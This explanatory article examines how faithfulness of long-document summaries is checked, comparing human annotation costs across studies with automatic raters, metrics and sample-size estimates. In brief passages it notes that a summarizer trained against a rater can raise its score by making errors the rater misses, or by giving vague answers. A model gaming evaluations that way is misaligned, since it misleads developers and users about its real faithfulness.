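# Checking Long-Document Summaries for Faithfulness: The Cost of Human Annotation and When Automatic Raters Can Replace It

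## What it means to check a long summary against its source

A summary is faithful when its source document supports every statement in it. The term comes from research on automatic summarization, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more) reads a document and writes a shorter version. These models write fluently, but they also get details wrong and add things the document does not contain. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice these errors. To find them, someone has to check the summary against the document.

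A person can check a summary of a news article against its source in minutes. Checking a summary of a long document takes hours. Long documents here range from several thousand words to books of 100,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit language models process). Researchers therefore want to use an automatic rater, a program that labels statements as faithful or unfaithful. The program is usually another language model with written instructions. Before asking whether this works, we need to know what the rater should look for and how to tell a good rater from a useless one.

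### Faithful, true, coherent, complete

A summary sentence is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. For example, a town inquiry might publish 400 pages of findings on the closure of a road bridge, and a model's summary might include the sentence "The chief engineer had asked for repairs in 2015." If he had asked in a letter that the inquiry never saw, the sentence is true but unfaithful, because nothing in the findings supports it. If the findings give the wrong date for the first cracks and the summary repeats it, that sentence is faithful even though it is false.

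*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both correctly gave the year as 2016. The researchers call this a factual hallucination, meaning correct information that the source does not contain. They thought summarizers should be free to add correct background knowledge, but noted that their field had not agreed on this. However, more than 90% of the material that models added from outside the articles was wrong, which makes that freedom look less attractive.

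That share has probably fallen, since newer models have more knowledge. The strict definition still has a practical advantage. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) observe in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that a checker needs only the document, not a separate answer key, to settle whether it supports a sentence. Settling whether the sentence is true can take open-ended outside research.

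Models can also get better at recalling facts from memory while getting worse at sticking to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on the two tasks separately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on memory, up from 63.2% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its score on the document task was 69.0%, down from 74.2%.

Coherence is much easier to check than faithfulness because a reader can judge it from the summary alone, without consulting the source (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *FABLES*). Completeness measures how much of the source the summary covers. *UniSumEval* (2024) defines it as the share of the document's key facts that a reader can infer from the summary. A summary can score perfectly on faithfulness by leaving out nearly everything. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the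 third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document fully supports this answer. They had to add a second check to disqualify such answers, because a model could otherwise raise its score by being vague.

### The standard procedure

Checking a summary usually involves four steps: splitting it into claims, finding the source passages that bear on each claim, labeling each claim, and combining the labels.

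A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. "He had asked for them in 2015" doesn't qualify, because a reader can't check it without knowing who asked for what. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adds that a claim must also mean the same in isolation as it did in context. Kim and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to split 130 summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims. They compared a random 100 of these with the summaries and found that none added information. In a further sample of 20 summaries, the splitting had omitted 3.8% of the sentences, most of them generic remarks about intrigue and danger.

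Checking a claim can require finding several passages that support it only when combined. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, give the example of a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One passage mentions the first acquisition, another mentions the second, and a third describes the strategy.

The label then depends on how much inference one allows. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, count a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, heavily imply or logically entail it. Metropolitansky and Larson ask whether a careful reader would naturally infer the whole claim without outside knowledge, and keep a separate "inconclusive" label for sources that are ambiguous or contradict themselves.

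A summary's measured error rate can depend heavily on whether partially supported claims count as errors. Kim and colleagues paid human annotators to label claims as faithful, unfaithful, partial support or can't verify. For summaries by GPT-4, the annotators marked 4.6% of claims unfaithful and another 16.0% partially supported. The error rate is therefore about 5% without the partially supported claims and about 21% with them. Under the definition of faithfulness given at the start, these claims count as errors because some part of each lacks support.

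### Averaging the labels or requiring every claim to pass

Suppose the summary of the bridge inquiry yields five claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the 400 pages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in the bridge in March 2017. | Page 31 | Faithful |
| The council closed the bridge in June 2017. | Page 58 | Faithful |
| The chief engineer had asked for repairs in 2015. | None | Unfaithful |
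| The closure lasted longer than the council had promised. | The promise on page 60, the actual length on page 310 | Faithful |
| Poor record-keeping runs through the whole affair. | Most of the document | Faithful |

If faithful claims score 1 and unfaithful ones score 0, the average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, which suggests a decent summary. Under the every-claim rule, the score is the lowest of the five labels, 0, so the summary fails. A second summary with only two faithful claims out of five would average 0.4 and would also fail the every-claim rule. Averaging therefore ranks the first summary above the second, while the every-claim rule scores them the same. However, the every-claim rule is the only one that flags the first summary for crediting the engineer with a request that the inquiry never found. Neither rule weighs claims by importance.

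Krishna and colleagues average over the claims in a summary, while Cheng and colleagues fail a whole response for one ungrounded claim. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) say that benchmarks with a single label per summary generally assume every claim must be supported, but they find that human annotators lean toward averaging.

On long summaries, the two rules give very different results. In Kim and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Opus was the most faithful summarizer by a wide margin, with 90.9% of its claims faithful. Yet only four of the 130 summaries had no faulty claims (a footnote in the paper puts it at five), and none of the four came from Claude 3 Opus. Length explains most of this, because each additional claim is another chance for an error. Claude 3 Opus's summaries contained about 23 claims each, so if errors were scattered at random, only about one summary in nine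 would have no faulty claims (0.909^23 ≈ 0.11).

### Why length makes checking harder

Except for the third, the claims in the table are roughly in order of difficulty. Checking the first two takes one page each. Checking the fourth takes two pages that are 250 pages apart, and a checker who finds only one of them cannot label the claim. *LongNovel* (2026), a test set built from Chinese and English fiction, uses runs of consecutive chapters so that finding an error requires comparing passages across chapters. Even after finding the right passages, the checker may have to work out what they imply. Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims about books and found that half required indirect reasoning to refute.

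The fifth claim concerns the document as a whole. Summaries of books contain many such claims, such as that the narrative jumps around in time or that the novel deals with the scars of colonialism. Kim and colleagues' annotators often knew at once whether one was right but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. One remarked that "an accurate citation would be the whole book."

The claim about the engineer's request takes more reading to check because the source doesn't address it. A checker can usually accept a claim at the first passage that supports it, and can normally reject one at the first clear contradiction. But to reject a claim on which the source is silent, the checker must rule out all 400 pages, since any skipped page might contain the support. A person who has read the whole document carefully can rely on memory, which is why Kim and colleagues hired people who had already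 read the books. If a program retrieves a few likely passages and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the claim is unsupported. Metropolitansky and Larson's system treats an absence of evidence as a failure of support, but by default it first widens the search in case it missed the supporting passage.

### Measuring how well a rater does

Suppose a person carefully checks 100 claims and finds 10 unfaithful and 90 faithful, and an automatic rater labels the same claims.

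| | Rater flags as unfaithful | Rater passes as faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unfaithful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Truly faithful | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The detection rate, or recall on the unfaithful class, is the share of unfaithful claims that the rater flags, here 6 of 10. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful claims that it flags, 9 of 90. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 6 of 15. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which is low if either is low.

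Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The rater and the human agree on 87 of 100 claims. The human labels 10% of claims unfaithful and the rater labels 15% unfaithful, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 78% of claims. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

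Compare this rater with one that answers "faithful" every time without reading anything.

| Measure | Rater above | Always "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0% |
| Precision | 40% | Undefined (no flags) |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 0.48 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0 |

When errors are rare, a rater that finds almost none of them can have the highest accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate raters on 320 responses, about 79% of which were grounded in their documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 81%, but it passed almost everything, and its F1 on the ungrounded responses was only 25 out of 100. The team chose raters by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores on grounded and ungrounded responses. The chosen raters had lower accuracy but roughly twice Gemini's F1 on the ungrounded responses.

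Another common fix is balanced accuracy, which averages the rater's accuracy on each class. The rater in the table scores (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%, and the one that always answers "faithful" scores 50%. By this measure, most raters in *LongNovel* got worse as the source grew from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%, though DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 78.5% to 83.0%.

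Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the detection rate is still 60% and the false-alarm rate 10%, but only 2 claims in 100 are unfaithful, about the share that annotators marked as plainly unfaithful for Claude 3 Opus. The rater then raises around eleven flags per 100 claims, and only about one is correct. The better the summarizer (the model whose summaries are under test), the less likely each flag is to be correct.

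### The argument for replacement

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) identified four assumptions behind using language models to judge text: that they can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cost-effective. The case for replacing human labels with an automatic rater's when checking the faithfulness of long summaries depends on five premises.

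1. Human checking costs too much for routine use.
2. Human labels are a sound standard.
3. Automatic raters cost much less.
4. Their verdicts are close enough to the standard.
5. They stay close when the summarizer changes, or when developers train it against the rater.

Premises 1 and 3 give the reason for using an automatic rater. Kim and colleagues call their own human checking "prohibitively expensive" for use during model development, but a rater that must read a whole book for every claim may also be expensive. Premise 2 is easy to overlook because researchers so often call human judgment the gold standard. If the human labels are systematically wrong, a rater can agree with them closely by making the same errors, and premise 4 would then hold without showing that the rater detects unfaithful claims.

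What counts as "close enough" in premise 4 depends on the purpose. A rater with a 60% detection rate might still rank two very different summarizers correctly, but it would be too unreliable for a lawyer who needs to know whether a particular summary is safe to use. No single comparison with human labels can establish premise 5, because such a comparison covers only the summarizers that existed at the time, and a new one may make different mistakes. Training a summarizer to pass the rater makes this worse, because the summarizer can improve its score by making the kinds of error the rater misses.

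## What one human-checked summary costs

The argument for replacing human checkers starts from the premise that they cost too much for routine use. Researchers have reported paying from under $2 to about $40 to have one summary checked, but these seemingly affordable prices may understate the cost for long documents. The lowest prices come from crowdworkers checking mostly short sources, and the $40 comes from a study whose annotators had read the books before they were hired.

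### The formula

The wage bill for one summary is:

cost per summary = annotators × hourly wage × (reading time / summaries per document + claims × time per claim)

Reading time is the time a person needs to read the source once. Someone who has read all 400 pages of the bridge inquiry can check ten summaries of it without reading it all again, so the formula divides reading time by the number of summaries. This only works if the same person checks them all before forgetting the details.

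Checking time grows with the number of claims. The time per claim includes finding the right passage, since even a careful reader rarely remembers the page. It also depends on what the annotator must submit, because ticking "faithful" takes seconds but copying out the passages that prove it takes minutes.

The cost of checking a summary is the time one annotator spends on it, including reading the source, multiplied by the hourly wage and the number of annotators. A second annotator therefore adds only a few minutes of reading if the source is a news article, but a whole book's worth if it is a book.

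Krishna and colleagues' timings show why reading and checking are hard to separate. Their annotators judged summaries of short stories clause by clause. The median clause took 41 seconds, but the median for the first five clauses was 116 seconds. The researchers attributed the difference to growing familiarity with the story and the summary. One annotator tried skimming and concluded that "it's easier to read the entire document first."

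### How Kim and colleagues got book summaries checked for $40 each

Kim and colleagues considered it infeasible to pay people to read books of 100,000 tokens just to check summaries, so they needed people who had already read the books. They avoided famous books, which many people have read, because language models have probably seen those books and summaries of them during training, which would make the test too easy. They looked on the freelance marketplace Upwork for people who said they had recently read new English books for pleasure, and then bought electronic copies of the books these people listed.

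The study used 14 annotators, all native English speakers, and 26 books. The books average 121,000 tokens and range from about 50,000 to 244,000. All were meant to be from 2023 or 2024, but the published list includes one from 2020 and one from 2022. The list also reflects what freelancers read for fun. Twelve of the 26 books are labeled romance, and only one, David Grann's *The Wager*, is nonfiction.

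Five language models each summarized every book, which gave 130 summaries and 3,158 claims. Each annotator received all five summaries of a book in random order. The screen showed the claims beside the searchable text of the book. The instructions stated that most claims should not require rereading. For each claim, the annotator chose one of four labels, explained the choice where necessary and quoted the book as evidence. The annotators found evidence for all but 107 claims. They also commented on each summary as a whole, covering omissions, errors in chronology and similar problems.

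An annotator earned $200 per book, for work that took about 11 hours. The other prices follow from that:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26 books × $200 | $5,200 |
| Price per summary | $200 / 5 | $40 |
| Price per claim | $5,200 / 3,158 | $1.65 |
| Time per claim | 26 × 11 hours / 3,158 | 5.4 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $200 / 11 | $18 |

The last two rows are rough. The 11 hours is an average with a standard deviation of more than six hours, so someone who needed 17 hours for the same $200 earned less than $12 an hour. Elsewhere in the paper, the team gives the cost as $200 to $250 per book for around 10 hours, or $20 to $25 an hour. The 5.4 minutes per claim covers everything the annotators wrote, including the general comments. A label alone would have taken less time but would have been harder for others to check.

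### The reading that nobody paid for

In the formula's terms, Kim and colleagues set the reading time to zero. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Marc Brysbaert (2019) estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English fiction at about 260 words a minute and nonfiction at about 238. By the usual rule of thumb of three words per four tokens, the average book in Kim and colleagues' study has about 91,000 words. At the fiction rate, reading it takes a little under six hours, which costs about $106 at $18 an hour.

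| | Reading | Checking | Total per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator has already read the book | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Paid reading, five summaries per book | $21 | $40 | $61 |
| Paid reading, one summary per book | $106 | $40 | $146 |

These figures may be low, because people who expect to answer questions about a book probably read it more slowly than average. Reading the longest book in the set would cost about $213, more than the whole fee for checking five summaries.

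The bottom row is the relevant one for most people who need a summary checked. Researchers comparing five models pay less per summary because they check five summaries of each book. A reader who wants to know whether one summary of one document is safe to use doesn't get that discount, and neither does a developer who wants to test a single model on as many different books as possible.

Annotators who have already read the document for pleasure, and so don't need to be paid to read it, are hard to find outside popular fiction. Few people on a freelance marketplace will have read a 400-page inquiry into a bridge closure, for example. People who wrote such a document or worked on the case may know it well, but they may not be for hire, and they may not be neutral about what the summary should contain.

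Hiring the writers of the source documents to check summaries can work on a small scale. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues asked nine experienced writers to judge summaries of their own unpublished short stories, which averaged 4,327 tokens. They paid $50 for each story and its ratings, or $1,250 for 25 stories with about three summaries each. Seven of the writers also chose to mark and classify individual errors, which cost another $1,150 for 69 summaries. The ratings and the error marking each cost about $17 per summary, or about $33 together.

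That is close to the price of a checked book summary, though the stories are about one twenty-eighth as long as the books. In both studies the annotators already knew the text, so its length hardly affected the cost. The fees aren't strictly comparable, because the writers also supplied their stories. Subbiah and colleagues estimate that an outsider could need over an hour to read and judge one story and one summary. Reading a story of that length takes about 12 minutes at average speed, so most of the hour would go to judging. This suggests that checking a summary would still cost a substantial amount even if the reading were free.

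### What other studies paid

Krishna and colleagues paid annotators for the hours they worked. The freelancers who judged individual clauses earned about $15 to $16.50 an hour. The three who rated biomedical summaries as a whole earned $20 an hour, and two of them had doctorates in biomedical fields. Three people judged every summary. The stories averaged about 5,200 words and the biomedical articles about 3,100.

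With these rates, the formula gives a rough price for checking a short-story summary. A 5,200-word story takes 20 minutes to read. A typical 227-word summary contains perhaps 24 clauses, which take another 16 minutes to check at 41 seconds each. At $16 an hour, that is about $10 per annotator and $29 for three, if each story has only one summary. Having three people read a short story and check its summary costs nearly three-quarters as much as having one person check a summary of a book they have already read.

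Checking a summary costs more when it requires specialist knowledge, even if the source is very short. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023), people with medical training judged summaries of clinical trials. In one task, three experts each assessed 100 abstracts, averaging 293 tokens, along with a technical and a plain-language summary of each. In the other, three experts each assessed 50 summaries that combined the results of several trials, with about 1,450 tokens of source text per summary. Each assessment took 10 to 20 minutes.

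The three freelancers cost a little over $3,700 in total. The paper is unclear on whether this covers both tasks, because it describes the experts on the second task as newly recruited. The price was about $25 per item if it covers both, or about $37 per abstract if it covers only the first. The hourly rate was at least about $27 or $37 respectively, well above what the readers of novels earned. The experts filled in a questionnaire about each summary as a whole and highlighted the problem passages, so they did not check every claim separately. Shaib and colleagues say their evaluation was not larger because medical expertise is expensive.

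Crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks online, cost much less. *UniSumEval* cost more than $30,000 for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each, with three workers per judgment. The sources averaged 2,092 words, and the workers were shown a program's verdict and highlighted passages from the source while they judged. Much of the money must have gone on measuring completeness and conciseness, for which the workers went through 101,013 pairings of key facts with summary sentences. To measure faithfulness, they checked 8,133 summary sentences for errors. The published total does not separate the two, so $15 is too high a price for faithfulness alone.

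Several of the same researchers later paid far less for much the same work. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a cost of just over $750 for 420 summaries, again with three crowdworkers per task and covering completeness and conciseness. The team saved some money by reusing key facts that the earlier project had already paid people to verify. Even so, $1.79 per summary seems suspiciously low, because it leaves about 60 cents for each worker. That would pay for about five minutes of work at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and the team paid more than the minimum.

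Five minutes per summary is enough for a short news story, and most of the sources were short or medium-length. But the collection also includes government reports, which average roughly 3,600 words and take 15 minutes to read. The team had six summaries of each document checked. A worker who checked all six would have had about half an hour, which is workable, but a worker who checked only one would not have had time to read the report. The team may have paid more for long documents. Either way, $1.79 is not a reliable estimate of what it costs to check a summary of one.

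The table puts the prices side by side. The last column divides by the number of annotators.

| Study | Source length | Annotators | What they judged | Price per summary | Per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 121,000 tokens | 1 who had read the book | Every claim, with evidence | $40 | $40 |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 4,327 tokens | 1, the story's author | Ratings and marked errors | $33 | $33 |
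| Krishna and colleagues (estimate for stories) | 5,200 words | 3 screened freelancers | Every clause | $29 | $10 |
| Shaib and colleagues | 293 to 1,450 tokens | 3 with medical training | Questionnaire | $25 to $37 per item | $8 to $12 |
| *UniSumEval* | 2,092 words | 3 crowdworkers | Three qualities | $15 | $5 |
| Song and colleagues | Mostly short to medium | 3 crowdworkers | Three qualities | $1.79 | $0.60 |

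No row covers a long professional document that experts have to read from scratch, which is the case that would worry a hospital or a law firm, but the formula can give a rough idea of the cost. At an assumed 300 words per page, the bridge inquiry is 120,000 words long. Reading it at the average speed for nonfiction takes 8.4 hours, and checking 24 claims at 5.4 minutes each takes another 2.2 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, one engineer or lawyer would cost about $1,060, and three would cost about $3,200. If each expert read the inquiry once and checked five summaries of it, the cost for three experts would fall to about $1,150 per summary. Real costs could easily be higher, since few people read technical findings as fast as ordinary nonfiction.

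The $40 price is near the bottom of the range for long documents. It covers one annotator at $18 an hour and excludes reading time. Adding annotators, paying a higher wage, or including reading time would each raise the price, and professional documents tend to involve all three.

### What the wage bill leaves out

The formula covers only the hours spent on the summaries. Researchers must first find people who can do the work, and the cheapest candidates often can't. Krishna and colleagues first asked crowdworkers with good track records to spot planted errors. The crowdworkers scored 62%, when guessing would have scored about 50%. The team then paid nine freelancers $15 an hour to take a screening test and hired the six who scored at least 85%. The three who had experience with biomedical articles judged the biomedical summaries for a bonus of $30 each. The team hired three more people to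 rate whole summaries, because the first group's clause-by-clause work might have influenced their overall scores.

Workers who pass a screening test may still be careless later. *UniSumEval* admitted only crowdworkers with a perfect score on a ten-question test, then made a fifth of all tasks attention checks to catch workers who simply agreed with the program's suggestions. The answers to these checks were already known, so they produced no new labels. Workers also received a $25 bonus for every 500 good annotations in a row.

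Subbiah and colleagues looked for writers to serve as annotators through creative writing programs' mailing lists, posts on X and direct emails, and screened them by degree or portfolio. Because the stories were unpublished, they also had to obtain informed consent and ask three AI companies not to keep the texts for long or train on them. Checking summaries of medical records or confidential contracts would require similar paperwork, and probably more of it.

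Kim and colleagues had to buy 26 books and convert them to plain text. Copyright prevents them from sharing the books, so another team that wants to add a sixth model to the comparison must buy them again. One set of annotations took one and a half to two and a half hours, so the researchers used a customized interface with a search function and a way to save unfinished work. When they sorted the unfaithful claims by type of error, they set aside 42 of 247 because the annotators' explanations were unclear.

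The $5,200 is exactly 26 times $200, so it appears to include none of this, nor the pay for second annotators. Kim and colleagues hired a second reader for only two of the books, to see how often two people would agree. Hiring one for every book would have added at least another $5,200, and the team would have had to find a second person who had already read each novel.

The annotations took about 286 hours in total, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Fourteen people working in parallel finished much sooner. The summaries date from February 2024, and the paper came out at the start of April. Adding people shortens the wait this much only if they have already read the books. Otherwise, each new annotator must first spend about six hours reading.

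## What that price rules out, and cheaper ways to use human readers

At $40 a summary, Kim and colleagues could afford to compare five finished models once. Someone developing a summarizer needs many more comparisons, because every change to the model changes the summaries.

### Old labels don't carry over to new models

A faithfulness label applies to one claim in one summary. When a new model summarizes the same novel, it makes different claims, and someone has to check those too. The 3,158 labels that Kim and colleagues collected cover summaries that five models wrote in February 2024. They are still useful for testing an automatic rater, which can label the same claims, but a developer can't use them to measure how faithful a newer model is.

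Some of the preparation carries over. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (a 2024 position paper) urges researchers to reuse error categories, guidelines and interfaces, and to collect human judgments in a form that others can extend to new summarizers. Someone who knows the book still has to check the new claims, though, and a person who read a novel for pleasure in 2023 has probably forgotten much of it by now.

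The books also become less useful as tests over time. Novels that were new in early 2024 now have reviews and plot summaries, and later models may have trained on these, or even on the summaries and annotations that Kim and colleagues published. A fair test of a current model therefore needs books from a short period, recent enough that the model hasn't seen them but old enough that somebody has read them. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) describes a partial remedy, replacing the names of characters and places so that models are less likely to recognize a story. That would be awkward here, because readers who know a book by its original names would have to translate the names in every claim.

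Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints (copies of a model at successive points in its training) and wants to know which one writes the most faithful summaries. If each checkpoint summarizes the same 26 books, the team has 520 summaries to check. This costs $20,800 and, at 2.2 hours per summary, takes 1,144 hours, or about 29 weeks of full-time work. A large AI company could easily pay this but would probably mind the delay. For a university group, $20,800 is a lot to spend on choosing a checkpoint.

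### How many summaries a comparison needs

Twenty-six books may also be too few. Suppose that 78% of one model's claims are faithful, about the share for GPT-4, and 82% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the number of claims needed per model is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.82 × 0.18) / (0.82 − 0.78)² ≈ 1,560

At 24 claims per summary, that is 65 summaries. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors in the same summary usually aren't. A model that confuses two characters will probably get several claims wrong. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per summary and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same summary. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15. Each model then needs about 3,360 claims, or 140 summaries, at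 a cost of $5,600.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. At a correlation of 0.10, each model needs 215 summaries, which cost $8,600. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 78% versus 80%, takes about 580 summaries and $23,000 per model even at a correlation of 0.05. One round of changes to a model could easily produce a difference that small.

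By the same calculation, a comparison using 26 summaries per model can reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. That is enough to separate Claude 3 Opus from GPT-4, which were almost 13 points apart in Kim and colleagues' data, but 26 summaries are far too few to rank GPT-4 against GPT-4 Turbo, which were half a point apart.

Testing both models on the same books reduces the number of summaries needed. A book that is hard to summarize lowers both models' scores, so comparing the models book by book removes the variation they share. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.3 across books, the number of summaries falls by 30%, from 140 per model to 98. The saving is larger when readers have to be paid to read the books. At the earlier estimate of $106 for reading an average novel, testing two models on separate sets of 140 books would cost about $41,000, compared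 with about $18,000 for testing both on the same 98 books.

### What researchers check in practice

Few researchers pay for samples of this size. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from June 2018 to September 2022 that tested summarizers on datasets whose summaries averaged at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, nobody evaluated the long summaries by hand. That includes 11% in which people judged only short ones. Most of the remaining 44 papers evaluated fewer than 50 summaries by hand, and only 12 included any statistical analysis. In 20 papers, the researchers complained that the length of the texts made human evaluation slow, difficult or expensive.

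Only two of the 44 teams had released their raw labels. When Krishna and colleagues wrote to teams that had evaluated summaries of biomedical articles, those that did not share their labels cited lost access and compliance problems. Labels that have already been paid for are therefore often unavailable for testing automatic raters.

More recent surveys cover generated text in general, not just long summaries. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers from major language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share that used a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the model's judgments with human ones. Human evaluation also dipped in summarization as model judges spread.

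The counts in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), show a sharper fall. Among papers on generating longer texts, 61% included human evaluation in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. However, the number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled over those years, from 446 to 872, because the field grew so fast. Cost may not be the only reason the share fell, since some researchers may trust model judges more than they used to. Mei and colleagues also found that researchers hardly ever calculate the sample size they need.

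Human checks are rarer still in law, where mistakes can have serious consequences. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) reports that only 20% of studies checked their methods with human evaluation, and only 9% of those used legal experts.

Researchers who pay for human checks often limit them to what they can afford. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports human checks of summaries of a single book, and cites the cost of Kim and colleagues' study as a reason for not doing more. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) reports human ratings of 20 summaries, all from a dataset that the researchers chose partly because its summaries were shorter and so cheaper to evaluate. These ratings may not apply to the longer summaries the method is meant for.

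### Labeling half the claims

Labeling only some of the claims in each summary would save money. Krishna and colleagues tested this with labels they had already collected, drawing a different random subset for each annotator and comparing the resulting scores with those from full labeling. With half the claims labeled, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two sets of scores was 0.78 to 0.89. If there are no ties, this means 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. Some of that agreement is automatic because the full set of labels includes the sampled half.

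The spread between annotators' scores rose by 30 to 40%. For biomedical summaries with 30% or less of the units labeled, the spread was wider than when annotators gave each summary one overall rating.

Krishna and colleagues point out that partial labeling works best on summaries with many errors, which they considered acceptable because the summarizers of the time made many. If six of a summary's 24 claims are wrong, checking a random half will miss all six less than 1% of the time. If two are wrong, which is typical of Claude 3 Opus, it will miss both 24% of the time, and it will miss a single error half the time. A developer can still average over many summaries, but someone who needs to know whether one summary is safe to use can't rely on labels for only half its claims.

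Halving the number of claims labeled per summary doesn't halve the cost of a comparison either, because it then takes more summaries. Comparing 78% with 82% takes 202 summaries per model at 12 claims each, instead of 140 at 24 claims each. The table assumes one summary per book and the same correlation of 0.05.

| Claims labeled per summary | Summaries per model | Cost if annotators already know the books | Cost if they must be paid to read |
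|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 140 | $5,600 | $20,400 |
| A random 12 | 202 | $4,000 | $25,500 |

Partial labeling saves 28% when the reading is free. When the reading must be paid for, it costs more than full labeling, because reading the extra books costs more than checking the skipped claims would have.

### Highlighting the relevant passages

If finding evidence takes most of the time, software that highlights the right passages should help. Krishna and colleagues tested this on summaries of short stories, using 50 units with planted errors and 50 unaltered ones. Some annotators saw no highlights, some saw highlights from the best of eight programs the team tried, and some saw highlights the researchers chose by hand.

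| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per unit | Median for the first five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 s | 115.6 s |
| Automatic | 92% | 48.2 s | 84.6 s |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40.4 s | 60.4 s |

Even the hand-picked highlights made almost no difference overall. They sped up work on the first few units, when annotators didn't yet know the story, so they may be more useful for checking a handful of claims than a whole summary. The automatic highlights were also unreliable, since the program put the right sentence among its top three for only 61% of units.

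In a questionnaire, annotators said that highlights helped least when the source didn't support the claim. They still had to search the rest of the text before they could confidently reject the claim. Highlights therefore save the least work on unsupported claims, which are the ones a check is meant to find.

Highlights seem to help more with short texts. In *HoT* (2025), people checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions nearly 25% faster when the supporting facts were highlighted. Layout can also help when the source is a collection of documents. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared source documents arranged on a two-dimensional canvas with a plain list, keeping the links to evidence the same. People were more accurate with the canvas, but the clearest gains were in identifying relevant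 documents, not in judging whether those documents supported the summary.

### Choosing different readers

Hiring people who have already read the source saves more than any of these tools. But these readers mostly know popular fiction, so the results may be a poor guide to how a summarizer handles contracts or medical records.

Cheaper readers are available for any document, but their labels may be unreliable. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowdworkers marked errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information in the source had marked it as wrong. This would presumably happen more often with longer sources.

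### Letting a language model help the reader

Besides highlighting, a language model can find passages, explain how they bear on a claim and suggest a label. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, found that experts extracting details of events from news reports worked 25% faster with a model's suggestions, which they adopted 60% of the time. When checking faithfulness, though, working faster is useful only if the reader still catches the model's mistakes.

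In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured both. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened species. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved by a search program, and another had a language model's explanation of the answer without the article.

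| What the reader had | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. Readers with the model's explanation worked almost twice as fast as those with the article, but they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. Most of this weakness doesn't show in their overall accuracy, because they also rejected very few correct answers. The differences in accuracy between the groups weren't statistically significant.

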